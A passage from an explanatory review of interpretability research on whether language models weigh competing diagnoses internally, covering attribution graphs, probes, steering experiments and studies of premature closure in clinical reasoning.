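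*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later paper by members of the same team, makes a more general claim about the internal workspace that Axios reported. According to *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026), which looks for such a workspace in a robot-control model, the team's position is that the workspace acts as a working memory but doesn't control everything. Swapping two concepts in it changes which language a model reports for a passage, but not the language in which it continues the passage. The diagnoses a model can report might therefore differ from the ones that determine its next question.

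Lindsey and colleagues are also cautious about how much weighing they found. They write that models seem to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. In a case of breathlessness, they could not tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain would be under two heart conditions. Their evidence that several candidate diagnoses are present and influential is therefore stronger than their evidence that findings determine how much weight each one gets.

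### Internal states, written steps or more computation

Wang's position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, makes the fullest case for looking inside the model to study reasoning in general. It compares three hypotheses about what multi-step reasoning mainly depends on.

| Hypothesis | What carries the reasoning | What should affect the answer most |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The sequence of internal states | Changing those states |
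| Written | The content of the written steps | Changing that content |
| Compute | The amount of computation, in any form | Adding or removing computation |

Suppose the invented patient from earlier lacks finding 2, which makes B more likely than A. A model writes "finding 2 is absent, so B is now ahead" and answers B. If the written hypothesis is right, replacing that sentence with one that favours A should change the answer. If the compute hypothesis is right, the sentence helped only by giving the model more steps of computation, and filler of the same length should work equally well. The latent hypothesis predicts that the model's internal states will often favour B before the sentence appears, and that altering those states can change the answer even if the sentence stays the same.

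Each hypothesis has some evidence behind it. Written steps clearly matter in systems that force the answer to depend on them, for example by passing them to a program that computes it. Extra computation often helps, and a small model that searches or samples many answers can sometimes beat a much larger one. For the latent hypothesis, Wang cites findings that a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer is correct before it has written out the reasoning. In another experiment, strengthening a few internal features improved accuracy without any written steps. Wang thinks the compute hypothesis can't explain why those particular features matter, and the written hypothesis can't explain why written reasoning is so often unfaithful.

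Wang also ran experiments on three models, comparing methods that used the same amount of computation. Methods that acted on internal states did best on grade-school maths problems, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods that acted on the written steps did best on questions that required a written plan for finding information, by 2.3 points. Extra computation did best on harder maths problems, by 3.4 points, and no approach was clearly best on coding problems. Disabling the relevant internal states did more harm than corrupting the written steps on the grade-school problems, but less harm on the questions that required a written plan.

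The margins are small, none of the tasks was medical, and a written plan would be expected to matter in a task that requires one. Wang treats the latent hypothesis as a default for ordinary tasks, but says it would be in doubt if experiments with equal computation repeatedly showed either that editing written steps affected answers more than editing internal states, or that extra computation alone produced the same gains.

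Even if Wang is right, a model could do all its reasoning internally and consider only one diagnosis. The latent hypothesis is about where reasoning happens. On the internal-weighing view, several diagnoses also compete there.

### Learning from finished cases

Supporters of the early-commitment view mostly test models on clinical tasks and don't look inside them. They begin by arguing that models learn from exam questions and published case reports, which usually supply the important findings and have a known answer. A model trained on such texts gets a lot of practice at naming a disease from a complete set of findings, but much less at deciding what to find out next or whether it knows enough to answer.

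Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues make this argument in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). They tested 32 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on blood cancer cases in which the models had to request information one item at a time. They suggest that poor information-seeking may emerge in any system that learns mainly from complete cases, including medical students, who they think make similar errors. They expect that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and they recommend training that includes testing hypotheses step by step.

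Two other groups also blame the way models are assessed. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", and that benchmarks may reinforce this by rewarding only the final answer. Their Mass General Brigham study tested 21 models, the newest of which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Rao says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models are very good at naming a diagnosis once the data are complete but struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

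In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) similarly object that multiple-choice tests assume one option is correct and reward choosing it. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found them better at responding to obvious danger than at noticing missing information. They suggest this may be because signs of urgency are more prominent in the training data. They want developers to reward models for declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

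The training explanation is plausible, but none of these groups tested it by training a model differently. Braitsch and colleagues also suggest that their results may arise because models find information less reliably in the middle of a long text and tend to do worse over many turns of conversation. Newer models did better in the same study, which doesn't rule out a lasting limit but makes it harder to infer one from a single set of models.

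Some research on models' internal states also suggests that they commit early. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined a method that feeds a blend of the most likely next words back into a model, instead of one chosen word. In principle, this could keep several lines of reasoning going. But in QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model, the blend had almost the same effect as its most likely word alone. The researchers think this is because training on next-word prediction biases models towards a single word.

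That result is weaker evidence about diagnosis than it may seem, because there was usually little to collapse. The blends were already about as uneven, on average, as a 96-to-4 split between two words. When the model was less certain, the choice tended to be between prepositions or punctuation marks. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch to reason without words did show signs of keeping alternatives open. One of them answered 94.5% of questions correctly with its latent steps and 13.8% without them.

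A model trained on cases with a single answer may still learn to consider several answers. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses mathematically how a simplified model learns to search a network of connected points. The model can learn to keep several plausible routes under consideration even when each training example shows only one. It is not known whether anything similar happens when a large model learns from case reports.

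Early commitment is also hard to distinguish from weighing that finishes quickly. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked the preferences of Qwen3, an open model, among a fixed set of answers. On average, the preference settled before the model began to write its answer, and it usually matched that answer even on tasks where the model was less accurate. A model that had compared all the options would show the same pattern, since it too has to reach a preference before answering.

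Rao and colleagues contrast models with clinicians, who they say preserve uncertainty and refine their differential diagnoses. But their study included no clinicians, and they say it was not designed for that comparison. And if experienced physicians rely mostly on recognition, as Elstein and Schwarz thought, a model that goes straight to one diagnosis may be doing what an expert does. Failing to notice when a patient doesn't fit the diagnosis would be a more important difference.

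### Keeping the candidates outside the model

The explicit-structure view is mostly implied by the systems people build. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, come closest to stating it. They argue that language models don't separate producing fluent text from making decisions under uncertainty, and have no explicit record of how likely each disease is. In the MoBayes system, the language model only interprets the patient's replies and words the questions. A separate program updates the probabilities, chooses the questions and decides when to stop.

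Their best argument is a comparison in which the model and the program had the same knowledge. The researchers asked a leading language model how common various findings were in each disease and put its answers in a table. Using this table, the program diagnosed simulated patients better than the same language model did when it ran the consultation itself. Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from how the system used the knowledge. They also value being able to inspect every update and to raise the certainty required for a diagnosis without retraining.

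This is good evidence that models use their knowledge inefficiently during a consultation, but it doesn't show that they fail to weigh candidates. A model might weigh them internally but badly, or inconsistently from one turn to the next. The program is also limited, because it can only consider diseases in its table and assumes that findings occur independently among patients with the same disease. It would count fever and chills as two separate pieces of evidence, even though they usually occur together.

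In a weaker version of the view, the model could keep the list itself, in its written reasoning. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so their results provide little evidence of how well that works. Their failure rates also counted every answer that didn't earn full credit, which for a differential diagnosis meant including every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that listed most of the right candidates could therefore still count as having failed.

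### Where the views overlap and where they part

A model can activate several candidates and still commit too early. In one of Handler and colleagues' examples, a patient described recurrent hand tremors but gave little context. Grok 3, a 2025 model, produced a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice. The researchers present this as premature closure because the model should have put more emphasis on getting a proper evaluation. They define premature closure in models as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which describes the response but not what was active internally. The explicit-structure view is compatible with both of the others, because an outside record could help a model whether it weighs candidates badly or doesn't weigh them at all.

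The views do lead to different expectations on four points, although the researchers themselves rarely spell them out.

| Test | Internal weighing | Early commitment | Explicit structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the leading candidate internally | A rival that was already active takes over | No rival is ready to take over | No firm prediction |
| Examine the model's questions | They separate the active candidates | They mostly support the first diagnosis, or stop too soon | They separate candidates reliably only with an outside record |
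| Add contrary evidence | The candidates' weights shift roughly in proportion | The diagnosis changes too little | The shift is reliable only if something tracks the probabilities |
| Compare the stated rationale with what affected the answer | It may omit candidates that mattered | It often justifies a choice already made | It is accurate when the answer has to depend on it |

When researchers suppress a model's first diagnosis and a rival appears, the model could have worked out the rival only then, because the symptoms are still in the text. To establish that the model weighs diagnoses internally, researchers also need to show that the rival was active before the suppression.

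Contrary evidence is most informative when it is strong enough to reverse the ranking of the candidate diagnoses but not overwhelming. The absence of finding 2 in the invented patient is evidence of this kind. A test result that ruled out A completely would probably change the diagnosis even of a model that had committed to A.

The model's stated rationale is the least useful of the four for choosing between the views. A model might weigh three candidate diseases and mention only the one it chose, or it might recognise one disease immediately and accurately name the finding that identified it.

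## Tracing a diagnosis inside one model

Lindsey and colleagues mapped which diagnoses were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku for one patient, then suppressed the leading one. Mapping them first let the researchers tell whether a rival diagnosis was already active. They published the case in March 2025 with three shorter ones. Their evidence comes from attribution graphs, so how much it shows about diagnosis depends on how researchers build these graphs.

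### How an attribution graph works

Following a model's individual neurons doesn't reveal much, because most respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. This replacement is made of features, each ideally responding to a single concept. Training pushes it to reproduce the original layers' output while keeping few features active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

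The replacement only approximates the original model. In a smaller research model, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt to account for the difference between the two networks. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

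Freezing attention also makes it easy to calculate how much one feature directly affects another:

influence of feature 1 on feature 2 = activity of feature 1 × strength of the connection between them

A feature's activity is the sum of all the influences on it, provided that sum passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pregnancy feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a preeclampsia feature, while a blood pressure feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to the same feature. They contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the preeclampsia feature has an activity of 3.2 if nothing else affects it.

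The attribution graph diagrams these influences from the words of the prompt to one token of the answer. Even for a short prompt, it can contain millions of links. A program removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test its predictions on the original. The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with attention frozen, the method nearly guarantees the expected effect on any feature directly connected to the suppressed one. Changes in the model's answer are therefore much better evidence.

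### A pregnant patient with two candidate diagnoses

The main case is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia.

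Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word doesn't appear in the prompt. Some of them respond most strongly to the word itself, others to its symptoms or to any discussion of the condition. The main path in the graph ran from the patient's findings to these features, and from there to features for further symptoms of preeclampsia. Pregnancy had the strongest influence on the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a model could get to "visual disturbances" just because the phrase often appears near words like "headache" and "gestation" in medical texts, but then the links should run straight from the words of the prompt to the answer.

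Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, such as an inflamed gallbladder, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for the symptoms of preeclampsia switched off too. The model's most likely question was then about decreased appetite, which the researchers describe as a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

### What the suppression shows

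This is good evidence that two candidate diagnoses were active and that one of them affected the model's question. The gallbladder features were active before the researchers intervened, so removing the model's first choice didn't create the alternative.

It is less clear that the gallbladder features produced the new question about appetite. Many conditions that cause nausea and abdominal pain also reduce appetite, so the model could have arrived at the question directly from the symptoms. The reported experiment suppressed only the preeclampsia features. Suppressing the gallbladder features as well would be a better test, because the question should then become less likely if it depends on them.

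The case also doesn't show that the model gave each diagnosis a weight that tracked its probability. A link in the graph measures how much one feature influenced another on this prompt, not how much a finding should change the odds of a diagnosis. Pregnancy had the strongest influence on the preeclampsia features, but pregnant women also get gallbladder disease, so the patient's blood pressure is much more useful for telling the two apart. To test for weighing, researchers could change her blood pressure to normal in the prompt and check whether the preeclampsia features become less active and the gallbladder features overtake them.

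The case also doesn't show that the model chose its question to tell the two diagnoses apart. Lindsey and colleagues describe the symptoms it favored as "confirmatory evidence" for preeclampsia. Asking about vision is also a good way to separate the two, because gallbladder disease doesn't normally affect eyesight. But a model that only went from its leading diagnosis to a typical symptom would ask the same question as one that compared both diagnoses.

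A different patient, such as the invented one with candidates A, B and C, could show which strategy a model uses. Finding 1 is the most typical sign of A but is nearly as common in B and C. A model looking for a typical sign of A would ask about finding 1, while a model trying to separate the candidates would ask about finding 2.

How strongly researchers suppress features is also a problem. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their original activity. These features are never negative on ordinary text, so a negative setting puts the model in an artificial state. The researchers suspect they need such strong settings because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

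Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, that is active when a question is about something outside the model's knowledge. Pushing the feature far beyond its normal range made the model decline to answer, but setting it to values that occur naturally barely changed how often the model declined. A feature can therefore track a concept and let researchers control the model even if the model hardly relies on it.

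Che and Li propose swapping a feature's natural values between matched inputs. In the pregnancy case, researchers could record the activity of the preeclampsia features for the same woman with normal blood pressure and copy it into the original case. They would then calculate:

share explained = change after copying the value ÷ natural difference between the two cases

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model generates a question about vision 60% of the time when her blood pressure is high and 10% of the time when it is normal. If copying the lower preeclampsia activity into the original case lowers the 60% to 35%, the features account for (60 − 35) ÷ (60 − 10), or half of the difference. A low share wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the features, because other parts of it may carry the same information. But a high share would be much stronger evidence that it does use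 them than a change produced by an extreme setting. In another small model, a set of 147 grammar features did well on such tests, reproducing and restoring much of the behavior they were supposed to explain.

### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues give shorter accounts of three more cases. They report attribution graphs for these but no suppression experiments.

| Patient | Symptom the model asked about | Main features behind the answer |
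|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35, with a severe headache that began at the gym, nausea and dizziness | Neck stiffness | Bleeding around the brain; neurological symptoms in general |
| Woman, 24, with a severe headache, confusion, fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light | Rash | Meningitis |
| Man, 45, with a month of fatigue and worsening breathlessness, and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure; acute coronary syndrome; heart and circulation symptoms in general |

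In the first case, features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, even though the researchers say meningitis wasn't particularly likely. These features got part of their input from the features for bleeding around the brain. That is odd if the model was weighing the two conditions as rival explanations, because evidence for one should make the other less likely. A simpler explanation is that the model associates them, since both can cause a stiff neck and text about one therefore often mentions the other. Features for a disease can apparently become active without the disease being a serious candidate. This could also be true of the gallbladder features in the pregnancy case, although gallbladder disease fits that patient's symptoms much better.

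In the simplest case, the 24-year-old's, features for a stiff neck activated features for meningitis, which made "rash" more likely. The model wrote that asking about a rash would help to "differentiate between meningitis and other potential causes", but the researchers' summary of the graph doesn't include any other cause. The full graph may contain some. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give examples of written reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer.

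The chest pain case is the most relevant to whether the model weighs competing diagnoses. In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, while acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Lindsey and colleagues call chest pain an excellent question for distinguishing the two, because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome. The features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as expected, but those for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, so it isn't clear why they were active.

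The researchers doubt that the model compared the two diagnoses, and they can't tell whether its question was influenced by acute coronary syndrome being immediately life-threatening. A careful doctor might ask about chest pain just because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, which is different from judging which diagnosis is more likely. It is also possible that the features for heart and circulation symptoms in general would have produced the question without either diagnosis.

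### What the graphs leave out

All four cases are easy. Lindsey and colleagues say their examples have "textbook" symptoms and a clear-cut candidate diagnosis, and that real differential diagnosis usually involves much more ambiguity. They also chose cases where the method worked. Across all the prompts they tried, medical or not, the method gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time.

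Even a successful graph shows only part of what the model is doing. The pregnancy graph contained many other active features for medical concepts and symptoms, some with no obvious bearing on the diagnosis. The model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, so a path from findings to disease to question could be only one of several processes that produced the answer.

It is especially hard to see when a model has ruled out a diagnosis. The graphs normally include only active features, but a feature may be inactive because something else suppressed it. If a normal blood pressure reading switched off the preeclampsia features, the standard graph would omit them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find such features, which would suit diagnosis well because researchers can change one finding and keep the rest of the case the same.

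The original method also doesn't show why the model draws on some parts of the prompt and not others, because it freezes the attention pattern. This limitation is clearest with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified B as correct. This is a serious problem for studying how models answer medical exams, many of which are multiple choice.

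In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to explain attention. They split the score that determines how much one token attends to another into contributions from pairs of features. For the same question about the war, they found features that mark an answer as correct and draw the model's attention to it. When they moved those features to a wrong option, the model's answer changed. A similar analysis could show which of a patient's findings a model uses when it chooses a question.

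Studying one patient at a time has a deeper limitation. Queloz and Beckmann say that a graph like the one for the pregnant woman can justify trust only in that type of diagnosis in that type of case, because the links it reveals are specific to preeclampsia. They contrast this with a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A comparable discovery in medicine would be a mechanism that compares two candidate diagnoses in the same way for any pair of diseases. The links from preeclampsia to its symptoms could just be medical facts the model has learned.

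### Medical research since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the four medical cases, on Claude 3.5 Haiku or any other model. A lack of tools is no longer the main obstacle. The open-source program circuit-tracer can produce attribution graphs, and the website Neuronpedia displays them for selected models, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which also proposes a way to automate some of the grouping of features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study planning, again with attention frozen.

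Several groups have looked for medical features without tracing a diagnosis. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained features specifically for medical text in Gemma 2 and found some with clear clinical meanings, including one for how specific a diagnostic test is. Bouzid and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, found features for an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs in MAIRA-2, a model that works with medical images. An attribution graph is built from features like these, but finding them doesn't show that they compete or affect which question a model generates.

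The closest extension is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* by Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), which studied 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families using up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each labeled with one of 17 broad disease categories. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a category was more active on a note from that category than on a note from outside it about 80% to 92% of the time. The features responded much less to the name of a diagnosis alone than to a full clinical note. Strengthening the patterns for these categories produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the Qwen models.

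This covers far more patients and models than the work on Claude, and it includes interventions. But doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis and have recorded it. A feature that activates on a finished case may behave differently when the diagnosis is still open. The categories are also too broad for many differential diagnoses. Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome both count as circulatory diseases, so these features couldn't show whether a model was weighing one against the other in the chest pain case.

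## Whether information found inside a model is used

A pattern in a model's internal states can correlate with a disease without affecting anything the model writes. Researchers usually look for such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from internal states. Probes take little compute and work on any open model. Their use in medicine has also led to claims that models contain far more knowledge than appears in their answers, but the evidence for these claims is weaker than it looks.

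### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs a set of labeled cases through a model and saves the internal state at one layer for each case. The researcher then fits a weight to each number in the state so that the weighted sum predicts the label, for example whether a patient's message describes something hazardous:

P(hazard) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the internal state, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on cases that weren't used to fit it.

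The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high score shows that the internal state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction as well established. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous message produces the state (3, 1) and a harmless one produces (−3, 1). A probe that puts all its weight on the first number will separate them perfectly. But if the rest of the model responds only to the second number, it will give the same answer to both messages.

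Real models work similarly at the last step. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) explains that a model's preference for one answer over another is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state, with weights fixed by training. A probe also takes a weighted sum of these numbers, but its weights are fitted to the recorded outcomes, so the two sums can disagree.

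The information a probe finds inside a model sometimes differs a lot from what the model says. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers. On trials the model got wrong, a probe could still recover the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. In medicine, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that probes could read how strong the evidence for a claim was, although the grades the models stated did not show it.

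### Checking that a probe isn't fooling the researcher

An internal state often contains thousands of numbers, while a medical dataset may contain only a few hundred cases. With more weights than cases, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Testing on new cases reveals most of this overfitting, but a probe can also learn regularities in the data unrelated to how the model represents the concept.

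Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, address this by giving the probe a second, meaningless set of labels, such as assigning every word in the vocabulary to one of two groups by coin toss. If the probe predicts these groups as well as it predicts the real labels, its success is due more to its own ability to learn arbitrary labels than to what the model represents. A simpler check is to shuffle the real labels and refit the probe many times to see how often it does as well by chance.

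Neither check helps when something else in the data correlates with the label. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect a collapsed lung from the internal states of models that interpret X-rays. Some of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. When the researchers excluded the collapsed lungs with a drain, the AUROC for one model, Lingshu, fell from 0.79 to 0.60. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflated the scores, from 0.58 to 0.63 for a Qwen model. The probes did better on images with cleaner labels, reaching 0.72 for the Qwen model, even though the model itself tended to answer that there was no collapsed lung.

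If pushing a model's internal state in a particular direction changes its answers, the researcher should also push the state equally hard in a random direction as a control. Any large enough disturbance will change some answers, including some from wrong to right.

### A triage model that missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined probes with interventions on a medical task. They used 400 short cases. A physician wrote half, and the other half came from real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the other 256 were benign. The models had to identify whether each case contained a hazard and recommend what to do about it.

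Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Yet a probe trained on its internal states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap" and tried to close it in four ways. They tested one of these on Steerling-8B, a 2026 model that passes its computation through 33,732 labeled medical concepts, and the other three on Qwen:

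- On Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard to chosen values. Oddly, switching these concepts off corrected more misses than the other settings of the same kind.
- They trained a set of features on Qwen's middle layer, found 3,695 associated with hazards, and raised the top 20 to the level typical of hazards that the model had flagged.
- At layer 22, they added the average difference between the internal states for flagged and missed hazards.
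- At layer 23, where the probe worked best, they added the same kind of difference, at up to ten times the standard strength.

| Method, at its best setting shown | Missed hazards fixed | Correct flags lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 lost |
| Features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 lost |
| Difference added at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
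| Difference added at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

The best method fixed 24% of the misses. At standard strength, it fixed five misses and caused five new ones, while a random direction fixed seven and caused seven. At five times that strength, the random direction caused more misses than it fixed, while the chosen direction fixed ten more than it caused, so the direction probably matters. But the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they give no false-alarm rate for the steered model. If steering just made urgent language more likely, it would also raise alarms about harmless messages.

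The result for features is hard to interpret because nothing changed, even with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. But the method also replaces the layer's output with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally alter at least a few answers, so the intervention may not have taken effect. The features were also crude. They came from just 400 cases, and about 1,455 features were active on an average token, compared with about 235 in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

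### How big the gap really is

Basu and colleagues put the gap at 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards that Qwen flagged, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, 98%. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all cutoffs, while the share of hazards flagged, known as sensitivity, depends on a single cutoff. A model that rarely flags hazards can have low sensitivity even if it ranks cases well.

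Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The best probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96%), and the model 281 (70%). That is still a big difference, but some of it comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor", so advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't count. With a better list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%.

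The probe was also trained on hundreds of labeled examples of what these physicians regarded as a hazard, which the model didn't have. The model's prompt mentioned only a "clinical hazard requiring action". Of the 132 physician-written hazards, 37 concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions, and a model could reasonably fail to guess that a privacy complaint counted as a clinical hazard.

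A more serious concern is that most of the hazardous and benign cases came from different sources.

| Source | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that detected only who wrote the text would do well on this dataset. If it called everything written by the physician hazardous, it would be right about 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 benign cases, for an AUROC of

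(132 ÷ 144 + 188 ÷ 256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

Its accuracy would be 80%, higher than the model's. Basu and colleagues report the model's answers separately for each source, but the probe's results only for both sources together.

The overall figures limit how much of the probe's accuracy the source of the cases could explain. The best probe made 15 errors in total. Even if all 15 were on the 200 physician-written cases, it got 185 of them right, whereas calling them all hazardous would get only 132 right. The probe must therefore have picked up something about hazards as well as authorship. The real messages provide no such evidence, because calling them all benign would get 188 of 200 right.

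The probe may have detected little more than vocabulary. Basu and colleagues averaged the internal states over all the words in each message, and one physician wrote all the invented cases. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer they measured and 0.95 at layer 3, before the model had done much processing. The remaining layers raised it only to 0.98. A classifier that just counted words might have come close, but the researchers don't report one. It therefore seems premature to call this the model's knowledge of the hazard, since the words of the message contain the information and someone with labeled examples can extract it.

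The failed corrections also don't show whether the model uses that information. The push at layer 23 was only moderately aligned with the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases, so it didn't directly test what the probe had detected. Swapping natural values between matched messages, as Che and Li suggest for features, would be a better test.

### Changing the question and keeping the evidence

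One way to rule out vocabulary as the explanation for a result is to repeat the same evidence word for word and change only what it is meant to support. Kong and Li (2026) did this in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, using statistical checks on research studies. They call these checks "diagnostic", but the study does not involve medical diagnosis.

In one of Kong and Li's examples, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade maths before one group received a new program. The similar trends support using the other group as a comparison for a question about sixth-grade maths, but they have no bearing on a question about ninth-grade maths. Kong and Li wrote 49 such pairs. They trained a probe on 144 separate prompts to classify whether the evidence favored the claim, challenged it, left it unresolved or concerned a different question, and counted a pair as a success only if the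 probe classified both halves correctly.

The probe succeeded on 21 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, 21 for Qwen3-8B and 18 for Llama-3.1-8B, all small open models. These numbers are modest, but the controls are much better than in the triage study. Probes refitted on shuffled labels 1,000 times rarely did as well. When the researchers left out the evidence, the probe for Qwen2.5 got no pairs right. Classifiers that used only the text got at most four right. The probe still got 21 right when its training examples excluded the type of check it was tested on.

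The model's own highest-scoring answers were right for only four pairs. The probe's training on labeled examples may again explain part of this difference. But a classifier trained on the model's scores for the four possible answers was right for only eight, so some of the information in the internal state apparently didn't reach those scores. Kong and Li claim only that the information can be recovered, not that the model uses it to answer.

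The design would work well for diagnosis. For the invented patient from earlier, finding 2 is most common in disease A and rarest in B, so its presence favors C over B but A over C. A probe that only detected a link between finding 2 and C would give the same answer for both comparisons. Success on many such pairs would be evidence that the internal state represents how a finding affects a particular comparison, which is close to what weighing two diagnoses requires.

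### Maps of medical knowledge

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) used four methods to study where five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B, process medical information. They plotted how internal states for different diseases or drugs cluster, measured how sensitive the model's output was to the weights in each layer, removed layers one at a time, and replaced a layer's output on one prompt with its output on another.

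The last two methods are interventions, so they provide some evidence that the model uses the information. In one test, the researchers measured how far restoring a single layer's original output moved the model back towards one answer, such as angina, and away from another, such as pneumonia. Llama 3.3 70B seemed to process most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Knowledge about symptoms appeared in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and knowledge about drugs mostly in layers 15 to 45. The evidence for diseases pointed to layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37.

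These maps are too coarse to show whether diagnoses compete. Removing a whole layer disrupts everything the layer does, and a layer that matters for both angina and pneumonia may never compare them. But the maps do show why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the internal states for successive stages of Parkinson's disease partly curved back on themselves, so some late stages were closer to good health than earlier stages were. A probe that measures severity along a straight line could do badly on such a curve even though the stages are all distinct.

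### Why the probability of a word isn't the probability of a disease

The probabilities a model outputs for the next word may not be a substitute for a probe, because they can differ from what doctors call pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in. If a model gives "sepsis" a probability of 30% as the next word, that does not necessarily mean it represents the patient as having a 30% chance of sepsis.

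A language model learns how texts continue, not how often patients fall ill. Published case reports feature unusual diseases, so a model trained on them should predict an unusual diagnosis at the end of one, even if most patients with the same symptoms have a common disease.

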